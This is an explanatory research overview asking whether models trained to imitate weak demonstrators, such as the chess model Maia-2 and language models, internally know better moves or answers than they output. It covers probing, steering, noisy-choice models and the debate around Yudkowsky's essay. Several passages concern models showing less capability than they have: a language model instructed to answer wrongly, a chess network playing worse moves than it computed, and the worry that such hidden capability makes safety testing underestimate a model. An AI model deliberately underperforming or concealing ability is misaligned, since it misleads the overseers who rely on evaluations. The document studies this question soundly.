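# Do models trained to imitate weak demonstrators internally know stronger behavior?

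## What it means for an imitator to know more than it shows

Imitation learning trains a model, called the imitator, on records of behavior. Each record pairs a situation with the action that a person or program, called the demonstrator, took in it. Training adjusts the imitator until it predicts the action from the situation. Large language models are first trained this way on text that people wrote, and so are programs that copy human chess players. People make mistakes, and an imitator that predicts people well will reproduce their mistakes. It is much less clear whether the imitator internally represents the better action when it outputs the worse one, or represents only the worse one.

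*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao et al., 2024) introduces a neural network of the same name that predicts a human chess player's move from the board and both players' ratings. This skill conditioning lets a user get a beginner's move or an expert's from the same fixed weights. Suppose a bishop is under attack. With the rating set below 1100, the model's top choice ignores the attack and loses the bishop, but at 2000 or more, its top choice is the best move. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender et al., 2026) collects more than a million positions in which Maia-2 goes from a blunder at the lowest setting to the best move at the highest. It counts a move as a blunder if it lowers the estimated chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. Since the board and the weights are the same at both settings, the model might represent the best move internally even when it predicts the blunder, but the change in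 output alone doesn't show whether it does.

The ratings here are Elo ratings, which a formula computes from a player's results against other rated players. Only the difference between two ratings matters. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins roughly 75% of the time. Tang and colleagues point out that some players on Lichess, the online server that supplied their games, are 2600 points apart. Lichess uses a related formula called Glicko-2, whose ratings can be interpreted in much the same way.

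### The prediction objective

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the imitator's task as approximating the demonstrator's policy, the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. The training data usually record only the action the demonstrator took, and not, for example, that the demonstrator had a 30% chance of doing something else.

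Training recovers the probabilities anyway, because of the loss it minimizes. Write x for a position, a for the recorded move, and q(a|x) for the probability the model gave that move. The cross-entropy loss on this record is −log q(a|x), which is zero if the model was certain of the move and grows without limit as the probability falls toward zero. Now imagine a great many records of the same position, in which a share p(a|x) of the players chose each move a. The average loss is

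−Σ p(a|x) log q(a|x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

where the sum runs over the possible moves. H(p) is the entropy of the players' choices, a measure of how varied they are, and no change to the model affects it. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and equals zero only when q and p are identical. The lowest loss therefore goes to the model that matches the players' whole distribution, with every good move and every mistake at the rate at which players make it. A model that put all its probability on the best move would have an infinite loss as soon as one player missed it.

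With several demonstrators, the optimal imitator reproduces the average of their distributions. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that this average never has a higher expected reward than the best single demonstrator if the demonstrators all face the same situations and contribute equally. This is because the expected reward of the average distribution is the average of the demonstrators' expected rewards, which can't exceed the highest of them.

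That holds if the model's moves are sampled, each with the probability the model assigns to it. Always taking the most likely move may give quite different results. Suppose 100 beginners face the position with the bishop. Forty save it, and the other sixty make a dozen different errors. A sampled move saves the bishop 40% of the time, while the most likely move always saves it. But if 55 of the beginners make the same tempting capture, the most likely move always loses the bishop. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, which removes mistakes that differ from player to player but repeats the shared ones every time. Maia-2's blunders in the case above are its most likely moves, so they are shared mistakes.

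The example also shows that some seemingly "hidden" knowledge is visible in the model's full output. If 55 of 100 beginners play a wrong move and 40 play the best one, the model still gives the best move a 40% probability. But the output doesn't show which move is best, because it estimates what people play, and popularity is a poor guide to quality. The model knows more than it shows only if something in its internals separates good moves from bad ones better than its output probabilities do.

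*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) turns a requirement of this kind into a definition, for facts rather than moves. For each question, it pairs every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and measures the model's knowledge, according to a given scoring method, as the share of pairs in which that method ranks the correct answer higher. An external method may use only the model's output probabilities, including the probability it gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. An internal method may also use the activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. A model has hidden knowledge when an internal method yields a higher share than every external one. On about 1,700 factual questions put to three open language models, the internal method's share was higher by 40% on average in relative terms, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and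 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had failed to produce that answer in 1,000 attempts. These models had not been asked to imitate a weak demonstrator, so the result establishes only that such gaps can occur.

Real data almost never contain many records of the same position. After about fifteen moves, nearly every chess game is new, so an imitator has to use features of the board to estimate how often players will err. Which features it needs is debatable.

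### Three senses of "knows"

In the weakest sense, a model knows the better action if someone can decode it from the model's activations. Researchers do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a frozen network's activations. Probes have found much that never appears in the output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists sentence structure, facts about the world, and even the correct answer when the model gives a hallucinated one. Belinkov (2021) cautions in *Probing Classifiers* that probes can decode a lot even from networks with random weights, so high accuracy means little without a baseline, and that a flexible probe may memorize its training data.

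We can easily build a model that knows the best move in this sense and in no other. Suppose a network copies the board into its activations and then picks a legal move at random. The copy contains the whole position, so a probe as powerful as a chess engine could compute the best move from it. But adjusting the activations won't make the network play well, because no later part of it uses the copy. A little training won't help either, since the network would first have to learn chess.

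A small probe is less able to work out the answer itself, but it can still find information that the network doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained a network to judge whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter, a or b. Half of the strings also contained a c at a random place after the first letter, which was irrelevant to the task. A probe could still tell from the network's activations, well above chance, whether a string contained a c. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, mentions such "leftover" information, which later computation never uses. In chess, a probe that reads from the activations that a bishop is under attack also shows less about what the network knows than one that reads the move that saves it.

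Information can be encoded in a model's activations without being used, that is, without influencing what the model does. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the overlap between encoding and use in a language model instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They split the activations into 16,384 features and compared those that a truth probe weighted most with those that most affected the model's answer. The two lists shared only 11 to 14% of their entries. Removing shared features flipped between 13 and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Nearly all the flips were from "True" to "False", and the model got no more questions right than before.

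The next sense of "knows" therefore requires more than influence on the output. Some small intervention must make the model act on the information and thereby act better. One such intervention is steering, which changes the activations while the network runs, for example by strengthening a feature associated with some concept. Another is to change only the readout, the final mapping from the network's internal state to its output.

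Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed the activations of each intermediate layer of Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess network, through the network's own readout to see which move it would have played had it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move appeared at an intermediate layer, but the network ended up playing a different one, usually quieter and safer. Steering against the preference for safe play recovered 71.7% of these forgotten solutions. Luck is a poor explanation, even though some right moves will appear by chance across fifteen layers, because in 97% of the puzzles the network's separate estimate of who is winning also favored the right move over the one it played. Leela learned from games against itself, with the help of search, so it had no weak demonstrator to copy. But it shows that a network can compute a better move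 and play a worse one without being trained to underperform.

In the most demanding sense, a model knows more than it shows only if brief training, on far less data than it first learned from, reliably brings out the better behavior, including on cases left out of that brief training. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the code-writing model Codex, similarly counts a model as capable of a task if prompting, a comparatively small amount of fine-tuning or "model surgery" gets the model to do it, provided the technique draws on existing abilities and doesn't add new ones. That condition is the main difficulty, because a few thousand examples can also teach a network something new, and the two cases look the same from the outside.

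### Where the knowledge could come from

Even if Maia-2, set to play as a beginner, passed all of these tests, that wouldn't show that copying beginners taught it the better moves. Tang and colleagues trained a single set of weights on 169 million games by players of every level, including experts. They also trained the model to predict which moves were legal and who won the game, and the winner alone carries some information about which moves are good.

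Language models have another source of such knowledge, the general pretraining that comes before they imitate a particular demonstrator. Ravichander and colleagues give a small example. They trained simple models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed them for the tense of the main verb. The probe was 84% accurate on models that started from pretrained word vectors and 60% accurate on models that started from random ones. Guessing would be 50% accurate, so most of the tense information the probe found came from the earlier training that produced the word vectors.

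The remaining possible source of stronger knowledge is the demonstrator's own behavior. Whether a chess beginner overlooks an attack presumably depends on what the attack looks like, so an imitator may need to represent the attack to predict the oversight well. Only knowledge that arises this way would show that predicting weak behavior is enough to produce stronger knowledge. A model can also learn good moves from better demonstrators in its data or inherit them from pretraining, so a strict test needs a model that has never learned from anything better than the weak demonstrator, and such models are rare.

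### Why it matters

People mostly judge what a model can do by watching what it does. If a model can know much more than its output shows, they may underestimate it, which is a problem for anyone who relies on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. Jiao and colleagues also worry about education, where developers use models to simulate students, because a simulated novice that makes a novice's errors may still have an expert's knowledge, which would make it a bad model of what the student knows.

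Codex was an early practical case. In 2021 its developers gave the model a programming problem after three worked solutions to other problems. The model wrote worse code when those solutions contained subtle bugs than when they were clean. The gap grew with the size of the model, and an explicit instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The developers thought the effect was unlikely to be due much to unfamiliar input, since the training data contained plenty of poor code. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) traces the effect to the training objective. Buggy code in the data tends to be followed by more buggy code, so the model is trained to predict further bugs, even though the user wants the best code it can write. Codex clearly could write better code than it did, but it very likely learned to do so from better programmers in the same data, so the experiment provides no evidence on the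 strict question.

The strict question matters most where no better demonstrators are available. The Codex paper notes that most people find it hard to write code without bugs, and that aligning models more capable than their supervisors is an open research problem. If models that imitate fallible people come to know better than those people, ordinary human records may be enough to learn from, and the remaining work is to elicit that knowledge. But if the models learn only those people's habits, they will have no such knowledge for prompting and steering to elicit, and better work will have to come from some other training signal.

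## The view that predicting flawed people requires knowing better

This view holds that an imitator can know more than its demonstrators even when they are weak, because predicting people's mistakes is hard, and a model that becomes good enough at it will have worked out what those people got wrong. The view's best-known defender is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues against the common belief that OpenAI's GPT language models can't become smarter than people because they learn from text that people wrote.

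### Predicting text and writing it

Predicting a text can take far more ability than writing it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer can pick 89 and 97, multiply them, and write "8633, 89, 97". A model that predicts the page from left to right gets 8633 first and has to factor it. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them instantly, but factoring the product is so hard that widely used encryption depends on it. Yudkowsky concedes that GPTs won't be able to do this.

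More ordinary texts are also harder to predict than to write. Scientists writing a paper's results section report what happened in their experiment, while a predictor has to foresee it. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of doctors' case histories. A doctor can record the course of an illness without understanding it, but predicting the next line requires some model of the disease.

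None of these writers makes a mistake. Their text is harder to predict than to write because they have information that the predictor lacks. Yudkowsky discusses errors separately, and distinguishes predicting human errors, which GPTs learn to do, from imitating them. He compares the model to an actress who plays you by guessing your errors and acting them out. Even if she guesses them all correctly, she isn't necessarily as error-prone as you are.

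That is the step that matters for weak demonstrators, and it has a gap, because the actress may know how you always misspell "rhythm" without knowing how to spell it. The discussion between dxu and habryka in *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"* has the same gap. dxu asks whether a model trained on human text would reach human-level intelligence internally before its output matched people's. habryka expects it to develop many vastly superhuman abilities, such as memorizing more facts than anyone alive or writing code faster. Those abilities don't require the model to know the right answer where people get it wrong.

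### Planning and tacit knowledge

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that a flexible model that learns to imitate human decisions should come to approximate the process that produced them, if its training favors simple explanations. That process involves planning, so a good imitator should learn to plan. But Krueger doesn't expect it to learn exactly the right process. A person may plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and the imitator might learn to plan without learning that limit.

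Krueger is concerned about safety because a planner that differs from the human one may pursue goals that nobody intended. The same argument also suggests how an imitator might come to know better moves. Suppose a chess beginner looks two moves ahead. If the imitator has learned a general procedure for looking ahead, with the depth set to two, then changing the depth to six would make it play better. But a procedure that can only look two moves ahead would predict the beginner equally well. Krueger is also unsure how much the argument matters, and notes that people may act on context that the model lacks, in which case the model may learn something very different.

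Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, lists five ways an imitator could outperform people. One involves tacit knowledge, which people use in their judgments without being able to state it. For instance, they can often recognize a persuasive text without being able to write one. In Cunningham's formal model, a text has several features, each coded +1 if present and −1 if absent, and its quality is a weighted sum of these numbers. People judge finished texts with the correct weights, but write using conscious beliefs about the weights that are partly wrong.

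Suppose the correct weights for three features are 3, −2 and 1, but a writer believes they are 3, 2 and 1. Including a feature adds its weight to the text's quality, and leaving it out subtracts its weight. The writer includes all three and gets a text of quality 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. A model that has learned to predict the same person's ratings has the correct weights. It could search the eight possible texts and find that leaving out the second feature raises the quality to 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Cunningham mentions a possible real case, a language model trained on people's ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, although the human writers may not have been trying to do what the raters wanted.

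In this example, people judge writing better than they write, and the model gains its extra ability by learning from their judgments, not by predicting their mistakes. Cunningham's model also includes a case that counts against the view. If one person records everything they have observed, and the computer starts from the same assumptions as that person, it ends up with the person's weights. It then predicts all of the person's answers perfectly, including the wrong ones, and stores no better answers.

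Better starting assumptions could change that. Cunningham imagines a language model that has learned a pattern from astronomical records that no astronomer knows about. Asked where Venus will be on June 16, it should answer as a person would, mistakes included. But if it has to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should give the true position. The same model would hold both the human answer and a better one. Cunningham knew of no clear real example, and here too the better answer would come from records of Venus, not from the astronomers' errors.

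### The noisy-choice derivation

The view also has a formal version, which does start from people's errors. It assumes that people choose noisily and make a bad choice less often the worse it is. Let Q(s,a) be the true value of action a in situation s, which in chess could be the chance of winning after a move. Let β be the demonstrator's reliability. The demonstrator picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), or in full

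P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows, the demonstrator comes closer to always choosing the best action. The denominator is the same for every action, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

log [P(a|s) / P(b|s)] = β(Q(s,a) − Q(s,b))

If β is positive, the left side is positive exactly when a is better than b. A perfect predictor outputs these probabilities, so its output ranks every action correctly even though the demonstrator often chose badly.

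Take three moves with win chances of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.20, and a player with β = 5. The exponentials are about 20.1, 12.2 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8%. A different β changes the probabilities but not their order:

| Reliability β | Move worth 0.60 | Move worth 0.50 | Move worth 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| 5 | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| 20 | 88% | 12% | 0.03% |

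We can also work backward from the probabilities to the differences in win chances. The logarithm of 57.4/34.8 is 0.5, and dividing by β = 5 gives a difference of 0.10 between the first two moves. Without knowing β, we could still tell that this gap is a quarter of the gap between the first and third moves. Even with β, we couldn't recover the win chances themselves, because adding the same amount to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged.

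The predictor can play better than its demonstrator with no further training. Raising each move's probability to the fourth power and rescaling the results to add up to one has the same effect as multiplying β by four. A predictor trained on the player who finds the best move 57% of the time would then find it 88% of the time.

The ranking doesn't depend on the exponential formula. *Stopped watches and data analytics* (Regan, 2017) models chess players with two numbers, a sensitivity s to small differences in value and a consistency c that governs large mistakes. If a move is worse than the best one by x, its probability is the best move's probability raised to the power exp((x/s)^c). The log ratio of two moves' probabilities is no longer proportional to their difference in value, but worse moves are still less likely, so the probabilities still rank the moves.

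Some evidence suggests that chess players behave roughly like this on average. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied endgames with at most six pieces, which computers have solved. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. A simple rule, in which a player is c times as likely to pick any given safe move as any given blunder, fits the overall error rates quite well. The best-fitting c was about 15 for amateurs in three-minute games and about 100 for top tournament players. With ten legal moves, six of them blunders, the rule predicts that amateurs will blunder 9% of the time and top players 1.5%.

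The derivation proves less about hidden knowledge than it seems to, because the true ranking is already in the output probabilities and so isn't hidden. The derivation also doesn't depend on how the predictor works. It would also hold for a giant table of how often players chose each move in each position.

But such a table would not help in new positions. If players' choices there depend only on how good the moves are, training should strongly favor a network that estimates move quality. Weak players' choices reveal less about move quality, so more of them are needed. With the three moves above, it takes about 70 recorded choices at β = 5 to make the estimated gap between the two best moves twice its standard error, and about 2,200 at β = 1.

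### Tempting mistakes

If players choose noisily, the best move is the most popular one at every level of skill (every positive β). Maia-2's blunders at the lowest rating break this rule. Many of them are probably traps, moves that look good until the player sees the opponent's reply. Regan (2015) observes in *depth of satisficing* that even chess engines may rate a trap as the best move at first and lower its value only when they search deeper.

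Proponents can answer that predicting even tempting mistakes requires knowing the truth. For example, two chess positions may look much alike and offer the same capture, which wins a pawn in one but loses to a quiet reply three moves later in the other. Strong players capture in the first position and mostly avoid it in the second. To predict their moves, a model has to tell the positions apart, and the surest way is to compute the refutation, the line of play that shows why the capture fails. Knowing how hard the refutation is to find also helps, because that affects how quickly the mistake disappears as ratings rise.

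The argument is much weaker for a model that only has to predict beginners. Suppose strong players make the capture 70% of the time when it is sound and 5% when it loses, while beginners make it 70% and 68% of the time. If both kinds of position are equally common, knowing whether the capture is sound lowers the model's average loss by 0.26 on strong players but only 0.0002 on beginners, about a thousandth as much. Computing the refutation still helps a little with beginners, but less than almost anything else the network could learn.

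Experiments with real players show a similar pattern. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used the original Maia models, the predecessors of Maia-2, each trained on players in one narrow rating range. The researchers added a search that explored 50 lines of play, guided by each model's own move probabilities and its own estimate of who was winning. At the best setting, the search raised the share of human moves predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated around 1900, and from 52.4% to 52.9% around 1500. Around 1100, the share rose only from 51.1% to 51.3%, with a standard error of about 0.1. When the researchers gave the search much more influence, accuracy fell for all three groups, and most for the weakest players, to 47.4%.

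So calculating better moves helps predict strong players but barely helps predict weak ones. The networks may already look ahead to some extent internally, in which case the gains measure only what the extra search adds.

Anderson and colleagues found stronger support for the view in their solved endgames. They trained an algorithm to predict whether an amateur would blunder, using 600,000 decisions, half of them blunders. It was right 55% of the time when given only the players' ratings, and 73% when given only the share of legal moves that were blunders. Also counting the good and bad replies open to the opponent raised this to 75%, and adding ratings and remaining time then brought no further improvement. The researchers also showed chess players two positions and asked in which one the player had blundered. The chess players were right 69% of the time, and the algorithm 79%.

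The opponent's replies matter because a blunder is hard to recognize when it is hard to punish. In positions with only one safe move, players blundered more often if most of the opponent's possible replies to the blunders were also mistakes. In positions where only one move was a blunder, the effect reversed, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

These results show that the true values of moves help predict errors. They don't show that a network would learn those values from the errors, since Anderson and colleagues took the values from a complete solution of the endgames. Knowing the good moves is also not enough to predict what people play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced the original Maia models, reports that versions of the chess engine Stockfish matched only 33 to 41% of human moves. The version that searched deepest matched the most, but still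 far fewer than the Maia models did.

### Replies under Yudkowsky's post

Few people who replied to Yudkowsky denied that text prediction keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level. They disagreed about what this means for actual models. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that a GPT would become much smarter than a human in the limit of perfect prediction. But he expected AI to transform the world well before it came near that limit, so his agreement leaves open how real models get their abilities.

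Christiano pointed out that a model might work something out in order to predict what a person would say, or it might reach its conclusion by predicting what a person would say. To tell these apart, we could ask the model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, and then to predict a person's step-by-step reasoning about the same story. If the second method works better, much of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. Copied reasoning can be very useful, but it gives us no particular reason to think the model knows better than the people it copied.

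Someone then asked Christiano why the difficulty of the task wouldn't matter for a model far from the limit. Christiano replied by describing a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but winning a third of the time is not impressive. The original Maia models were also far from the limit. According to Jacob and colleagues, the one trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 played hundreds of Elo points worse than those players.

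Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected to the step about errors, arguing that predicting a person's errors in detail would often waste a model's limited resources. He divided errors into systematic ones, which a model can often predict most simply by copying the process that causes them, and random ones, which are about as predictable as lottery numbers. This division leaves out the errors that the noisy-choice derivation relies on. No one can predict each occurrence of these mistakes, but how often people make a given mistake depends on how bad it is, and a model can learn that relationship.

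Kulveit also pointed out that human brains predict their sensory input, a task as unlimited as predicting text, so a task's difficulty reveals little about how smart a system will become by working on it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* uses the same comparison to defend language models, arguing that if people can be predictors at one level and much more at another, so can an AI. The two points are compatible, because learning by prediction neither limits a system to the human level nor guarantees that it will get there.

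Two other commenters argued about chess. titotal imagined a future GPT trained on every game played by humans and none played by computers. titotal agreed that predicting the world champion Magnus Carlsen would take a brilliant understanding of chess, but said the model would be learning to play human chess and the chess engine Stockfish would easily beat it. Tom Shlomi replied that if the game records named the winner before the moves, a good enough predictor could play at a superhuman level if prompted with "White wins". titotal answered that this would still be pattern matching on human games.

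Shlomi accepted that when a model predicts each step of a process from the steps before it, it can't do better than the process itself. This concession goes too far, because a model that always chooses the most likely move can beat the player it imitates if that player's errors really are noise.

A later reviewer on LessWrong thought that the title of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* claimed more than its argument supports. The title describes what GPTs are, while the argument is about the task they train on. Similarly, the task of predicting weak demonstrators can reward knowing the better action even if a given network never learns it.

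### The premise that carries the argument

Yudkowsky's examples prove that a predictor can become more capable than the people it predicts. The derivation proves that a perfect predictor's output contains the true ranking of actions, if people choose actions that are actually worse less often. The second result depends almost entirely on that premise. If people misjudge some actions in the same direction, a perfect predictor still predicts correctly how often they will choose each one, but those frequencies reflect how good the actions look to them.

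For chess players, the premise holds on average but fails in many positions. Anderson and colleagues had thousands of records of some common endgame positions, and in several of these, higher-rated players blundered more often than lower-rated ones. In the examples the researchers show, the player already had a forced win and had nothing to gain by gambling. Salant and Spenkuch, in *Complexity and Satisficing*, tested the premise on hundreds of millions of moves by highly experienced players. Their data contradict models in which people pick whichever option seems best to them, and economists usually interpret the noisy-choice formula as one of these models. Salant and Spenkuch favor a model in which people settle for a move that seems good enough and misjudge complicated moves more. In that model, how often players choose a move depends on how good it is and how hard it is to assess.

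Training on games by players of different strengths can partly make up for this. If a move becomes less popular as ratings rise, it is probably a mistake, even if most beginners play it. A model trained only on beginners' games can't learn from that comparison.

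## The view that an imitator learns only the demonstrator's shortcuts

On the opposing view, a model that imitates a weak demonstrator usually learns only the demonstrator's habits and blind spots, so it has no better action inside it for anyone to recover. For example, many chess beginners take the most valuable piece they can reach. To predict a player who always does this, a model only has to list the possible captures and compare the pieces' values. It doesn't need to evaluate whether the capture is good, because the player never checks.

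### What the loss rewards

A network that applied the beginner's rule and also worked out the best move would predict the beginner no better than one that only applied the rule, and the extra calculation would take up some of its limited capacity.

We can put a number on what such a calculation is worth. Let a be the player's move, f the features of the position that are cheap to compute, such as which captures are available, and v whether the tempting capture is actually sound. The best predictor that knows only f has an average loss of H(a|f), the entropy that remains in the player's choice. Working out v as well can lower that loss by at most

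I(a; v | f) = H(a|f) − H(a|f, v)

This saving is the conditional mutual information between the player's choice and whether the capture is sound, given the easily computed features. It is zero if the player is equally likely to make sound and losing captures that share those features. In that case, a bigger network or more data changes nothing. For the beginners in the earlier example, who treated sound and losing captures almost alike, the saving was only 0.0002.

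A saving of zero removes the main reason to expect the network to contain the better move. It doesn't prove that the move is absent, since networks often carry information they don't use.

A lack of data isn't necessarily the obstacle either. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* reports that each of the original Maia models learned from 12 million human games, and that Leela goes from random moves to superhuman play after a similar number of games against itself. Unlike Leela, which is rewarded for finding better moves, Maia is rewarded for matching the moves people make.

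### A demonstrator with a bias

Real players are rarely as blind as the rule-follower. A more realistic one has some sense of how good each move is, but misjudges certain kinds of move in the same direction every time. Take the three moves from the noisy-choice model, with win chances of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.20. Suppose the second is a capture, and the player likes captures so much that it feels 0.3 better than it is. The player now chooses as if the win chances were 0.60, 0.80 and 0.20:

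| Reliability β | Best move (0.60) | Capture (0.50, feels like 0.80) | Third move (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 42% | 23% |
| 5 | 26% | 71% | 4% |
| 20 | 2% | 98% | under 0.01% |

At β = 5, a perfect predictor gives the capture 71% and the best move 26%, so it ranks the moves in the same wrong order as the player. Working backward from these probabilities to the moves' values makes the capture look 0.20 better than the best move, when it is really 0.10 worse. Raising the probabilities to the fourth power made the unbiased player's imitator much stronger, but here it produces a player that captures 98% of the time.

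An unbiased player would produce the same numbers if the capture really were worth 0.80, so nobody could detect the bias from a player's choices in this position alone, however many they observed.

### When a mix of demonstrators helps

Suppose the data also include a timid player who is equally reliable but undervalues every capture by 0.3. This player picks the best move 79% of the time and the capture 11% of the time. The first player's choices imply that the best move is 0.20 worse than the capture, while the timid player's imply that it is 0.40 better. Averaging the two estimates makes the best move 0.10 better, which is correct.

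A model can do this calculation only if it can tell the players apart, by name, by rating or by their earlier moves. Otherwise it has only their pooled choices, and which move ranks first depends on the mix of players. With equal numbers of each kind of player, the best move gets 52% of the choices and the capture 41%. If three quarters of the players love captures, the capture leads by 56% to 39%.

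Even a model that knows who is playing needs a further assumption to work out which move is better. The same choices would also occur if the capture were really 0.20 better, the first player judged it perfectly, and the timid player undervalued captures by 0.6. The data determine the difference between the two players' biases, but not the size of either one. We got the right answer above by assuming that the biases cancel. If the players instead overvalue captures by 0.3 and 0.1, the average still wrongly favors the capture, by 0.10. Weak players share many of their errors, so this is a serious problem for a model that learns only from them.

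In the table, the bias stays the same as players become more reliable, so they choose the mistaken capture more often, just as they would a good move. Comparing players by rating therefore exposes the mistake only if the bias shrinks as players improve. Ratings help partly because they come from game results, which contain information about good play that the moves alone don't.

Variety in the positions could also help. If the player adds the same 0.3 to the value of every capture, the simplest predictor that is accurate across them may compute the value of each move and then add a bonus for captures. Finding that bonus inside the network and removing it would leave a better player. But the player's choices alone don't show whether the bonus is an error or something the player wants.

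### Goals, errors and Occam's razor

A player who captures too much may want to win and overrate captures, or may enjoy taking pieces. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this ambiguity is completely general. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behavior. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behavior π = p(R) and tries to infer R from it.

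Their first theorem is that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior when given that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behavior. So the chess player's moves are compatible with wanting to win, wanting to capture pieces, or wanting to lose but being bad at losing.

The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and find that this doesn't help. They construct three absurd explanations of any behavior:

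- The agent wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The agent gets a reward for doing exactly what it does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a penalty for doing exactly what it does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each takes only slightly more code than a description of the behavior. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because running any explanation produces the behavior. The absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest. Flipping the signs of both the reward function and the planner also adds almost no code, so a person's real goal and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

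These results hold for programming languages in which a few basic operations are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, partly because people disagree about what counts as rational.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is compatible with an imitator knowing better than its demonstrator. They give their observer perfect knowledge of the agent's behavior and of the environment. In chess, such an observer would know that the capture loses a bishop in three moves and how often the player will make it anyway. The only thing the observer couldn't infer is whether the player wanted to keep the bishop. The theorem rules out inferring a goal from behavior alone, but leaves open whether an imitator encodes facts about the world, including what each move leads to.

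A chess network might encode both the chance of winning and the same chance with a bonus for captures, and the demonstrator's behavior doesn't show which is the right standard. Researchers who look for hidden knowledge by labeling the best moves with a chess engine supply that standard themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions. They think the usual assumption, that people choose noisily but without bias, is too strong. Choosing a standard is easy in chess because everyone agrees that the aim is to win. It is harder for essays or advice, where people may disagree about which version is better.

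### Copied reasoning and reasoning in order to copy

Yudkowsky doubts that imitating human thoughts can produce powerful systems, because too much of human thinking happens below the surface. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano finds this plausible but far from obvious. He thought progress in language models had brought the odds to roughly 50-50 that imitating human thought would be competitive by the time AI transforms the world.

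In the exchange that followed, commenters distinguished two ways an imitator might optimize, meaning search for actions that achieve some end. It may optimize because the people it copies do, in which case it inherits their blind spots. Or it may optimize in order to imitate them. For example, a model imitating a player might search eight moves ahead, find that a capture fails, and then estimate whether the player will notice. In that case, the model has computed something the player didn't know.

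A model must contain the better move only if it searches beyond the player in this way. One commenter argued that the language models of the time looked much more like copies of human reasoning than like models that search this way, because it was easier to get them to solve a problem by having them imitate a person solving it than by giving them a prediction about someone's behavior that required the solution. The commenter took this as evidence about when models might begin to search this way, and didn't rule out that they would.

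Another expected the change as networks grow, because a full description of a human brain is very long, and a system that can reason about the wider world could work out some of a brain's features from how brains came to be. A third pointed out that such reasoning may be short to write down but slow to run, and a network has only a fixed amount of computation for each prediction. Others answered that a procedure only has to run fast enough to fit into the network, and that among those that fit, training mostly favors the ones that use fewer parameters.

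On the shortcut view, an imitator learns the demonstrator's rule because that rule is the predictor that takes the fewest resources. Whether it does depends on whether the resource is memory or computation. A long list of habits takes a lot of memory and little computation, while a general search takes little memory and a lot of computation. For a player with one simple habit, the habit takes little of either, but for a player with thousands of habits, the list may take a lot of memory.

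### Predicting moves without a board

In *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025) ran an extreme test of how well habits alone can predict chess moves. They sorted Lichess games into seven groups by the average rating of the two players, from 1000 or below to 2250 or above, and trained a separate model on between half a million and three million games from each group. Each was a 5-gram model, which treats a game as a string of words and estimates the next move from the previous four. The models have no representation of the board or the rules, so they can output illegal moves.

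Zhong and colleagues classified each new game by which of the seven models gave its moves the highest probability. Using the first 16 half-moves, eight by each player, this picked the right group 31.7% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing. Using 100 half-moves lowered the accuracy to 26.8%. The drop was largest for the strongest players, from 43.3% to 15.3%, barely better than guessing.

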